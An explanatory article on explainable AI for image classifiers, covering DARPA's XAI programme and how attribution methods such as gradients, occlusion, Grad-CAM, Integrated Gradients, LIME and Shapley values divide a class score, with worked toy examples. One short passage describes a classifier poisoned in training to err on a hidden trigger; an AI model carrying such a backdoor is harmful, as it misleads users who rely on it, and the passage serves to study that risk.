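# Explaining why an image classifier says "cat": what explainable AI can and cannot show about a single decision

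## What did explainable AI promise to show about a picture of a cat?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to show people why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer. Researchers apply it to medical scans, military intelligence and self-driving cars, but the standard example is a photograph that a program labels "cat". Such a program, called an image classifier, takes the pixels of a picture, scores each label on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. Anyone can check whether the label is right, but it is much harder to find out what in the picture or the program produced it, because nobody wrote down the rules the program follows.

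### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. A colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels has three such numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 1.44 million in all. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Image Classification*, a lecture at the University of Washington, shrink the problem until it fits on a page. Their picture has four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and there are three possible labels. The classifier holds one number, a weight, for each pairing of a pixel with a label. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the class score for that label. For "cat" the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1. The whole computation looks like this, with each pixel's product in its own column:

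| Label | Pixel 56 | Pixel 231 | Pixel 24 | Pixel 2 | Bias | Class score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 11.2 | −115.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 84.0 | 300.3 | 50.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0 | 57.75 | 4.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

(The lecture slide gives 61.95 for "ship" because it omits the bias.) The answer is "dog", and the table shows every step that led to it.

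Class scores can be any size, positive or negative, so classifiers usually turn them into probabilities with softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Stanford's course slides *Image Classification* (2025) use a photograph of a cat that scores 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which give probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so this classifier would label the cat a car. Each probability is a share of the total, so it depends on which other labels are on the list.

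A single layer of weighted sums is too weak for real photographs. It cannot even separate two classes of points on a plane if one class fills two opposite quadrants and the other fills the remaining two. Neural networks therefore stack many layers and put a simple non-linear step between them, most often one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without that step, the stack would be algebraically equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The number that a unit in the network produces for a given picture is called its activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. A small network on a Stanford course page uses 17 layers and 7,000 parameters to sort tiny pictures into ten classes. Networks in practical use have millions of parameters or more.

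Two designs dominate image classification. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each unit in the early layers responds only to a small area, so information from distant parts of the picture is combined only after several layers. According to *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), this local wiring can deprive the network of global context and bias it towards texture rather than shape. A vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words. Its central operation, self-attention, lets each patch use information from every other patch from the first layer onwards, with weightings that depend on the picture. *Do Vision Transformers See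 Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that a transformer's layers resemble one another far more than a convolutional network's do. An explanation that assumes the classifier progresses steadily from local detail to whole objects may therefore suit a convolutional network but fit a transformer badly.

In both designs, the weights come from training rather than from an engineer's choices. Engineers collect correctly labelled pictures, start from random weights, and measure the mismatch between scores and labels as a single number, the loss. The cat that scored as a car received a probability of 0.13 for "cat", so its loss is −log(0.13), or 2.04. A probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

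Image classifiers learn from examples because nobody knows how to write the rules directly. The pixels change when the camera moves, and they also change with lighting, posture, a cluttered background or grass in front of the animal. Farhadi and Pratt recall attempts from the 1980s that began by finding edges and corners and then had no obvious next step. No programmer ever isolated the essence of "catness", according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025). Networks learn the distinction from millions or billions of examples. Engineers can print every weight and activation in such a network, but they call it opaque because they can't describe what those numbers do in terms a person would use.

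### Programs that could print their reasoning

Earlier AI programs did not have this problem, or had a milder form of it. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used if-then rules written by people to advise doctors on drugs for blood infections and meningitis. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues on MYCIN's explanation facility, starts from the observation that both experts and laypeople are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. MYCIN's users could type WHY repeatedly to follow the chain of reasoning up to the program's main goal.

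UT Austin's *Explanation*, a teaching page, describes how a descendant of MYCIN explains its conclusions using the same rules it reasons with. To answer "why", the program finds all rules that lead to the conclusion and reports those whose conditions hold. To answer "why not", it takes the rules that would have led to the other conclusion and reports the condition that failed.

These programs had other weaknesses. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* describes hand-written logic as a first wave of AI that could not learn and handled uncertainty poorly, followed by a second wave of statistical models trained on large collections of data. The reasoning that the hand-written programs printed was also less useful than their builders had hoped. When MYCIN's developers tried to build a tutoring program from its explanations, they were surprised by how little those explanations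 helped students. Gunning and Aha conclude more generally, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. A full account of a neural network may have the same problem, since even a complete and accurate list of steps from a much simpler program did not give users the explanation they needed.

### DARPA's programme and its cat

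The term "explainable AI" owes much of its modern use to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Asking Why in AI* traces the field to the 1970s and describes the recent interest as a revival, but DARPA gave it money, a name and a picture. In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended user was someone who depends on a system's output without having built it, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to look more closely at a flagged activity.

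David Gunning, the manager who created the programme, summed up its aim in a diagram with two halves, "Today" and "Tomorrow". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), an update on the programme's progress, includes the version with the cat. Under "Today", a trained network receives a photograph and returns "This is a cat (p = .93)". A user beside it asks why the system did that, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Under "Tomorrow", the output reads "It has fur, whiskers, and claws", next to a small detail from the photograph labelled "It has this feature". The user's questions have all become statements, such as "I understand why" and "I know when to trust you".

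Two lines of output are unlikely to fulfil all of that promise. A list of body parts and a highlighted detail might explain why this picture received this label. They could help with "why not something else", though fur, whiskers and claws would not rule out a fox. They would hardly help with when the system fails, because that question concerns pictures the user has not seen. The promised answer also has the form of a MYCIN printout, as if the network contained a written rule about whiskers, which it does not. The same slides give a reason to hope for something close to such a rule. Gunning also presents the usual account, in which units in early layers respond to simple shapes and units in late layers respond to abstract concepts. If some late unit does respond to whiskers, an explanation could name it.

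DARPA sketched three routes from the first half of the diagram to the second.

- **Deep explanation** keeps the neural network but changes its design or training so that its internal features are easier to name, or adds a component that generates explanations. The call mentions a second network, trained in the manner of an image-captioning system, that would write the explanation.
- **Interpretable models** replace the network with something whose structure people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a model of causes and effects.
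- **Model induction** treats any classifier as a black box, feeds it many inputs, watches what comes out, and fits a simpler model that imitates it.

All three rested on an assumption that more accurate methods are harder to explain. The call describes "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees at the other end. A chart in the programme's presentations shows the methods as points scattered along a falling slope, which the programme aimed to push outwards. DARPA labelled the chart's explainability axis "notional". Nobody had measured how explainable a decision tree or a neural network was, and there was no agreed unit for doing so. The slope was a reasonable summary of researchers' impressions in 2016, but it was not evidence that an accurate classifier has to be opaque.

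### How the programme judged itself

Research ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders, Gunning (2016) had planned for the teams to work on common test problems in the second phase and for the psychologists to turn their theories into a computational model that could predict how good an explanation is. The managers dropped the common problems because they decided they would learn more from a variety. The computational model proved infeasible, so the psychologists delivered descriptive models instead.

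About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them guided by a researcher and 10,800 on their own, for instance through an online marketplace for small jobs. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a talk by Gunning's successor, Turek, lists the findings. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people do worse. The preference is the weakest of these results, since people may well like an explanation that is wrong. Later user studies have examined more closely whether explanations improve decisions.

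When the program ended, its managers concluded that no universal solution existed, because different people need different explanations. The cat diagram had shown one user and one explanation. A doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient differently than to a colleague or a review board. Similarly, a developer repairing a classifier needs finer detail than an analyst acting on its output, and a regulator wants to know whether a pattern of decisions meets the rules.

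The managers were more hopeful about accuracy than they had been in 2016. They reported evidence that explainability can improve performance, and reasoned that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance. Turek's example is Guided Zoom (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018). This method relies on the fact that a classifier's top few answers often include the right one even when its first answer is wrong. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, an ordinary convolutional network ranked the right breed first 86.9 per cent of the time and in its top five 98.9 per cent of the time.

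Guided Zoom tries to recover some of that difference by checking the evidence for each of the top candidate labels. For each label, it finds the part of the picture that most supports it and cuts out a patch around that part. A second network, trained on such patches from correctly classified pictures, scores how well the patch fits the label. The method then blacks out the patch and repeats the check on the next most supportive part, twice in all, before combining the scores with the original probabilities. With three candidate labels per picture, accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft.

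These gains are evidence against the idea that every step towards explanation reduces accuracy, but they don't fully support the managers' general claim. Guided Zoom adds a second network that processes close-up patches of the most informative parts of the image, rather than training the original network to explain its decisions. No person examines the patches. The result shows that a technique invented for explanation can help a machine classify images, not that it helps a person understand the classification.

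### What an explanation can be about

DARPA's six questions mix issues that are easier to judge separately. One is why the model gave this label to this picture, which a per-decision explanation addresses. Another is how the model behaves in general. In an example from Turek's talk, an attacker "poisons" a classifier during training so that it errs whenever a hidden trigger, such as a patch of a certain colour, appears in the picture. A perfect explanation of why the poisoned classifier recognised a cat in a picture without the trigger need not reveal the trigger. Users can learn when to trust the system only from its behaviour across many pictures.

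Explanations also differ in whether they are built into the model or added after training. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) distinguishes inherently interpretable models from methods that make an overwhelmingly complex model intelligible, for instance by approximating it with a simpler one near the case at hand. An inherently interpretable model has to compute its answer through parts that people can read. The other methods produce post hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a model that was not built to be explained. DARPA's model induction is purely post hoc, since it treats the classifier as a black box. Because a post hoc explanation is separate from the classifier's computation, the two may not match.

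Most of the later disputes involve the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" because of the sofa in the background. "It has fur, whiskers, and claws" would still be true of the animal, and most people would accept it as the reason. DARPA's call allowed for this outcome by suggesting that systems might use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a classifier's reasoning. Such a story can be useful, but meeting the user's expectations is not evidence that it matches what the network computed.

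Conversely, people may learn about the model from an explanation without learning about the world. In one of the programme's studies, researchers chose example scans to show radiologists how an algorithm had decided whether a patient had a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the condition. That may be the right knowledge for someone deciding whether to rely on the algorithm, but it should not be treated as a diagnosis.

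### Three things that "why" can ask for

Even a faithful explanation of one decision can answer more than one question, and the four-pixel picture shows how they differ.

Someone who asks why the classifier answered "dog" may want to know what evidence it used. In the table, 300.3 of the 437.9 points for "dog" come from the pixel with the value 231. Heat maps are meant to give this kind of answer for full-sized networks by colouring a photograph according to each pixel's share of the class score.

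The same person may want to know what would have changed the answer, which can be worked out from the table with some further arithmetic. "Cat" trails "dog" by 534.7 points, and no change to a single pixel can close that gap. Raising the darkest pixel from 2 to 255, the highest possible value, still leaves "cat" 28.7 points behind. If the pixel at 231 also drops to 215, "cat" wins by 0.1 points. The change therefore involves two pixels, and a list of the evidence used would have left out the dark one because it contributed nothing to the score for "dog".

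Or the person asking may want to see every step of the computation, which here means twelve multiplications and the sums in the table. A network in practical use can take billions of steps. Researchers who want to follow them look for circuits, which are small groups of units and connections that are enough to reproduce one behaviour.

One small table is enough to answer all three questions for the four-pixel classifier, because each pixel adds its own fixed product to the score regardless of the other pixels' values. In a deep network, non-linear steps make a pixel's effect depend on the values of the others, so its share of the score is no longer a single obvious number, and a method that finds a change big enough to flip the label may reveal very little about the steps in between.

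## How does a heat map say which pixels counted?

An attribution method produces the numbers behind a heat map by giving each pixel or region a share of the class score. There is no single obvious way to divide a deep network's score, so researchers have defined these shares in at least half a dozen ways. Different definitions can produce different maps for the same picture and network, so a reader needs to know which one was used.

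### Two toy cat detectors

Two invented models make the differences easy to calculate. Each takes two inputs, x₁ for whiskers and x₂ for ears, and returns a score for "cat". An input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

- **Model A** computes min(x₁ + x₂, 1). It needs either whiskers or ears, and having both adds nothing.
- **Model B** computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). It needs both, and one alone is worth nothing.

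Both models score 1 for a picture with whiskers and ears, and 0 for an empty picture. When only one of the two features is present, A returns 1 and B returns 0. Both are easy to build from the weighted sums and zero-clipping steps of an ordinary network.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear classifier, where a pixel's weight is the amount by which the score rises when the pixel's value rises by one. A deep network has no such fixed weight for each pixel. Close to one particular picture I₀, however, its class score S behaves roughly like a weighted sum:

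S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The list w is the gradient, with one slope for every number in the picture. A single backward pass through the network produces all the slopes, using the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights. A colour pixel has three slopes, and Simonyan and colleagues ignored their signs and coloured the pixel by the largest. The map ranks pixels by how much a slight change in each would change the score.

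A pixel's gradient can differ from its contribution, even in a linear model. In the four-pixel classifier, the weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, so the third pixel has the largest gradient. But its value is only 24, so it added 50.4 points, while the second pixel, with a value of 231, added 300.3. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives these contributions, and some researchers plot this product instead.

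The slope can also vanish in a deep network. Whiskers and ears add up to 2 in model A, above its ceiling of 1, so a slight change to either doesn't change the score. The gradient is (0, 0), compared with (1, 1) for model B, and A's map is blank even though A gives the picture its highest possible score. Researchers call this saturation, and it also occurs in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network, as a photograph gradually fades in from an empty image. The score for the right class rises early and then barely changes, so the slopes at the finished photograph can be small even for pixels the network relies on.

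### Covering part of the picture

Occlusion makes a large change to the picture instead of a tiny one. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the right label at each position. The map shows how far that probability falls when each part of the picture is covered.

One photograph shows a pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. When the square covers the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply and the most probable label becomes "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the channel with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer responds to some lettering, but the classifier's answer depends most on the wheel. A part of the picture can therefore produce a strong response in the network without having much influence on the label.

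Occlusion still fails on model A, because it hides only one feature at a time. Covering either the whiskers or the ears leaves the score at 1, because the other feature is enough, so the result is (0, 0) again. For model B it is (1, 1). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) made this objection to both gradients and occlusion in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, using a small network equivalent to model A. The zeros are correct for each feature separately, but a reader could easily conclude that neither feature mattered, even though hiding both would take the score to 0.

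### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of on pixels. Such a layer consists of many channels, each of them a small grid of activations that records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these grids in four steps:

1. Choose a label and compute the gradient of its class score y with respect to every activation in the layer.
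2. Average the gradients over all Z positions in channel k. The average is the channel's weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each channel's grid Aᵏ by its weight, add the grids together, and replace negative totals with zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

In symbols, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

Suppose a layer has two channels, each a two-by-two grid. The first has activations of 4 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, with a weight of 0.5. The second has 0 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row, with a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2.0 and −0.6 in the top row and 0.5 and −0.2 in the bottom row. The last step sets the negative values to zero, leaving only 2.0 and 0.5 in the left column. The map therefore shows where the layer found patterns that raise the chosen score. Selvaraju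 and colleagues discard the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes. Without that step, their maps sometimes covered more than the object.

The best-known demonstration of Grad-CAM uses a photograph of a cat and a dog. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, whereas guided backpropagation, a sharper variant of the plain gradient, gives nearly identical maps for both labels. But Grad-CAM's map is coarse. On the networks VGG and AlexNet it has 14 by 14 cells, so for a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The map locates the cat but cannot show that the stripes distinguished a tiger cat from other cats. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map, which restores details such as the stripes and the pointed ears.

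Saturation can also affect this method, because its weights are gradients at the finished picture. If whiskers and ears were two channels and the rest of the network were model A, both weights would be zero and the map would be blank.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid saturation by collecting slopes all the way from an empty picture to the real one. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, usually a black image, and blends it step by step into the photograph x. At each step it computes the gradient. For each pixel it then averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value:

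IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The map divides the difference between the two outputs among the pixels, assuming they all fade in together. The exact shares always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so comparing the total with this difference checks the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the difference, and they advise adding steps if it is further off.

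For the toy models, the blended input is (α, α), so the evidence adds up to 2α. In model A, the slope for whiskers is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. In model B, it is 0 until α reaches 0.5 and 1 afterwards. Both slopes average 0.5, and the same holds for ears, so the credit is (0.5, 0.5) in both models. The average doesn't show that all the credit comes from α below 0.5 in model A and from α above 0.5 in model B.

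DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, reaches the same (0.5, 0.5) for both models with one backward pass. It compares each unit's activation with its activation for the baseline and passes the differences back through the layers. The older layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passes shares backwards, using fixed rules that keep the total constant. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both methods can give different maps for two networks that return identical outputs for every input, so a map may reflect a network's wiring rather than its behavior. But a reader who wants to retrace the computation also needs to know about the wiring.

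### Hiding regions at random

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the photograph into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They produce many copies of the photograph with random selections of patches greyed out, and run the classifier on each copy. Then they fit a weighted sum g that predicts the classifier's output f from a list of ones and zeros, z′, recording which patches were visible. The fit minimises

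Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The factor π gives more weight to copies z that are closer to the original x, where D measures the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The sum also includes only a small number of patches, ten in the published picture examples. The map therefore shows which patches matter in the simple model that best imitates the classifier near this photograph.

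Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a photograph that included an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The patches LIME highlighted for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, and this made the mistake easier to understand.

For the toy models, LIME's result depends on π. The four possible copies have nothing hidden, the whiskers hidden, the ears hidden, or both hidden. If all four count equally, LIME gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models. If the weight halves with each hidden feature, so that the copies count 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the fit gives about (0.33, 0.33) for A and (0.67, 0.67) for B. Narrowing the neighbourhood further moves the results towards those of occlusion, (0, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. Whether the two models look alike therefore depends on a setting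 that the finished map doesn't show.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of their method. First, no selection of visible patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because sepia tone is a property of the whole image. Second, no weighted sum will imitate the classifier well if it is strongly non-linear even near the photograph. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the sampled outputs and showing the user the result.

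### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players who earned it together. For a picture, the players are its pixels or patches. Starting from an empty picture, one reveals the patches in some order and notes how much the score changes as each one appears. A patch's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

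The sum covers every set S of patches that leaves out patch i. Here d is the number of patches, v(S) is the score when only the patches in S are visible, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in S come before i. In model A, whiskers add 1 if they come first and 0 if they come second, and in model B the reverse, so their average contribution is 0.5 in both models.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this calculation under the name SHAP. They considered explanations made of a constant plus one number per feature, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties together. The numbers add up to the model's output, absent features receive zero, and a feature's number never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's hand-chosen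 weights do not guarantee all three. The example with halving weights lacks the first property, since the shares add up to 0.67 for A and 1.33 for B although both scores rise by 1.

Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's fitting procedure return Shapley values. With four patches, each copy showing one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25, and each copy showing two gets 0.125. The empty and complete pictures get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the classifier's scores for them exactly. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values from a sample of masked pictures.

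Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on the toy models but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input throughout the blend. Shapley values split the score equally, because neither input raises it alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

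### Different reasoning, same map

| Method | Model A (either is enough) | Model B (both needed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LIME with halving weights | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Every row is calculated correctly. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change, occlusion measures the effect of losing one feature, and the last two methods divide up a total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, cites an experiment with six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is probably harmless, because the methods measure different things.

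The last two rows are more worrying for anyone who hopes to learn the classifier's reasoning from a map, because models A and B behave differently but get identical maps. If a cat turns its head and its whiskers disappear, model A will still answer "cat" with full confidence and model B will not. Someone who reads "whiskers half, ears half" cannot tell which will happen. These methods are attractive because they treat interchangeable features alike and make the shares add up to 1. Whiskers and ears are interchangeable in both models, so each must get a share of 0.5, however much computing power is used.

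Sundararajan and colleagues presented Integrated Gradients as the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four new sets of conditions, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies. A uniqueness proof helps a user who wants those conditions, but it gives no reason to think that the resulting map describes the model's logic. Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features.

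One way to recover some of the missing information is to compare two kinds of method. An occlusion result of 0 beside a Shapley value of 0.5 suggests that another feature could replace this one, while 1 beside 0.5 suggests that the feature worked only together with another. Another way is to calculate a number for each pair of features by taking the score with both, subtracting the scores with each alone, and adding the score with neither. The result is −1 for model A and +1 for model B. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension of Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index, that uses such differences. But a picture with 50 patches has 1,225 pairs, which don't fit on a heat map, and larger groups can interact too.

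### What counts as "missing"

A photograph has no empty pixels, so any method that removes part of it must replace that part with something else. The choice of replacement changes the contributions even for the four-pixel classifier. The contributions to "dog" in its table, 84.0, 300.3, 50.4 and 0, implicitly compare each pixel with black. If each pixel is compared with white (255) instead, the same classifier and picture give −298.5, −31.2, −485.1 and 0. The second pixel, which counted most before, now counts for little because it was already nearly white. Every non-zero contribution is negative because an all-white picture would have scored higher for "dog" than this one did.

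Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so a pixel that has the baseline's colour always receives zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale cannot light up, however much the network relies on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several substitutes, each with its own drawback:

- A **blurred copy** of the photograph favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred.
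- An image as **different as possible** from the photograph avoids the blind spot, but it carries a good deal of information about the photograph and so does not represent absence.
- **Random noise** matches some pixels by chance and hides them, unless one averages over many noise images.
- **Other photographs** from the training data are more realistic, but the calculation needs more samples before the shares add up properly.

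*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ends without naming a best baseline. Researchers also sometimes disagree about what a given method substitutes for hidden pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out LIME's hidden patches, while Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as filling them with the average of neighbouring pixels.

People can also choose a different baseline deliberately, to ask a different question. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients at (1, 1) to a model that multiplies its two inputs. From the baseline (0, 0) the shares are (0.5, 0.5), and from (1, 0) they are (0, 1), since only the second input has changed. Changing the baseline in the same way also distinguishes the two cat detectors. From a baseline with whiskers already present, model A gives (0, 0) and model B gives (0, 1), because adding ears leaves A's output unchanged but raises B's by 1. Each map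 is correct for its own baseline, so a map is incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

The size of the regions has a similar effect. If an occluding square covers only the whiskers, the score of model A stays at 1 and that of model B drops to 0. A square that covers both whiskers and ears takes both scores to 0, so the models look the same. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so hiding one of them may change almost nothing. Hiding a large area has a clearer effect but cannot show which part was responsible. It also gives the network a picture unlike any in its training data, which makes a fall in the score harder to interpret. The finest detail a map can show depends on the borders of the super-pixels in LIME and on the choice of layer in Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers were less specific to the chosen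 label.

### Access and cost

| Method | What it needs | Work for one map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and one layer's activations | One forward and part of a backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One forward pass per position of the square |
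| LIME | Outputs only | One forward pass per masked copy |
| Shapley values | Outputs only | 2ᵈ forward passes for d patches, or a sample |

Only someone who has the network itself can compute gradients. Someone who can only send pictures to a company's online classifier and get probabilities back has to use the last three methods, which are slower. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a square 32 pixels wide has 169 positions if it moves 16 pixels at a time, and 37,249 if it moves one pixel at a time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network, though newer hardware will have reduced that time.

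Exact Shapley values take too much computation for almost any picture. Twenty patches require about a million masked versions of the picture, and fifty require more than a quadrillion. Using pixels instead of patches requires even more, since revealing the pixels of a 100 by 100 picture in a single order takes 10,000 runs. A Shapley map of a photograph is therefore an estimate from a sample, usually over patches, and two samples can give somewhat different maps.

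### Vision transformers

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values treat the network as a function from pixels to a score, so they work on a vision transformer without modification. Grad-CAM needs an extra step because it works on grids like those a convolutional layer produces. A transformer that divides a 224 by 224 pixel picture into patches 16 pixels wide holds a list of 196 vectors, one per patch. Many designs add one more vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches. The last step computes the class scores from this token. To apply Grad-CAM, programmers set the class token aside, put the 196 patch vectors back into a 14 by 14 grid, and treat each component of the vectors as a channel.

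Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer also requires choosing a suitable layer. If the class scores depend only on the class token, the patch vectors that leave the last layer don't affect the scores, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The activations have to come from an earlier point, where they can still affect the class token. Even then, the map is harder to defend than in a convolutional network, because Grad-CAM assumes that the activations at one position describe that part of the picture, and self-attention has already mixed the patches. LRP and DeepLIFT also need new rules. Their original rules cover weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, but self-attention multiplies activations by weights that themselves depend on the picture.

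A transformer's attention weights are easy to draw as a heat map, but they don't show how much each patch contributes to the score. For each patch, self-attention computes a set of weights over all the patches, and these weights add up to 1. Each weight is only the proportion in which a patch enters a mixture. Suppose the class token's attention weights are 0.9 for the sofa and 0.1 for the cat's face, and that at full weight the sofa would add 0 points to the "cat" score and the face would add 5. The sofa then adds 0.9 × 0 = 0 points and the face adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The attention map would highlight the sofa, although all the evidence came from the face.

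Raw attention weights also do not depend on the label being explained. The network computes them before it has any class scores, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has the same attention map for "cat" as for "dog". A transformer also has several sets of attention weights in each layer, and information can bypass attention through connections that copy a patch's vector directly to the next step. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar objection about an older type of language model, in which attention was only one of several routes from input to output. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers and allows for the copied vectors, which gives a better picture of where information could have travelled, but it ignores how much that information affected the class score. Other methods combine attention weights with gradients of the class score, which makes the map specific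 to a label but raises the earlier questions about gradients again.

### Which methods people use

In recent reviews of medical imaging, Grad-CAM is the most common explanation method wherever it is counted separately. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Grad-CAM and its close relatives appear in 21 of 32 studies, LRP in 5, Integrated Gradients or ordinary gradient maps in 4, and SHAP in 2. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counts 76 uses of explanation methods, including 36 of Grad-CAM, 9 of attention maps and 6 of SHAP. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies that used ordinary photographs. Eighty report no explanation method, and of the other 47, 31 used Grad-CAM and one used LIME. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* groups the methods more broadly. Of 305 studies with post hoc explanations,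 163 used visual maps such as Grad-CAM and 111 used methods such as SHAP and LIME.

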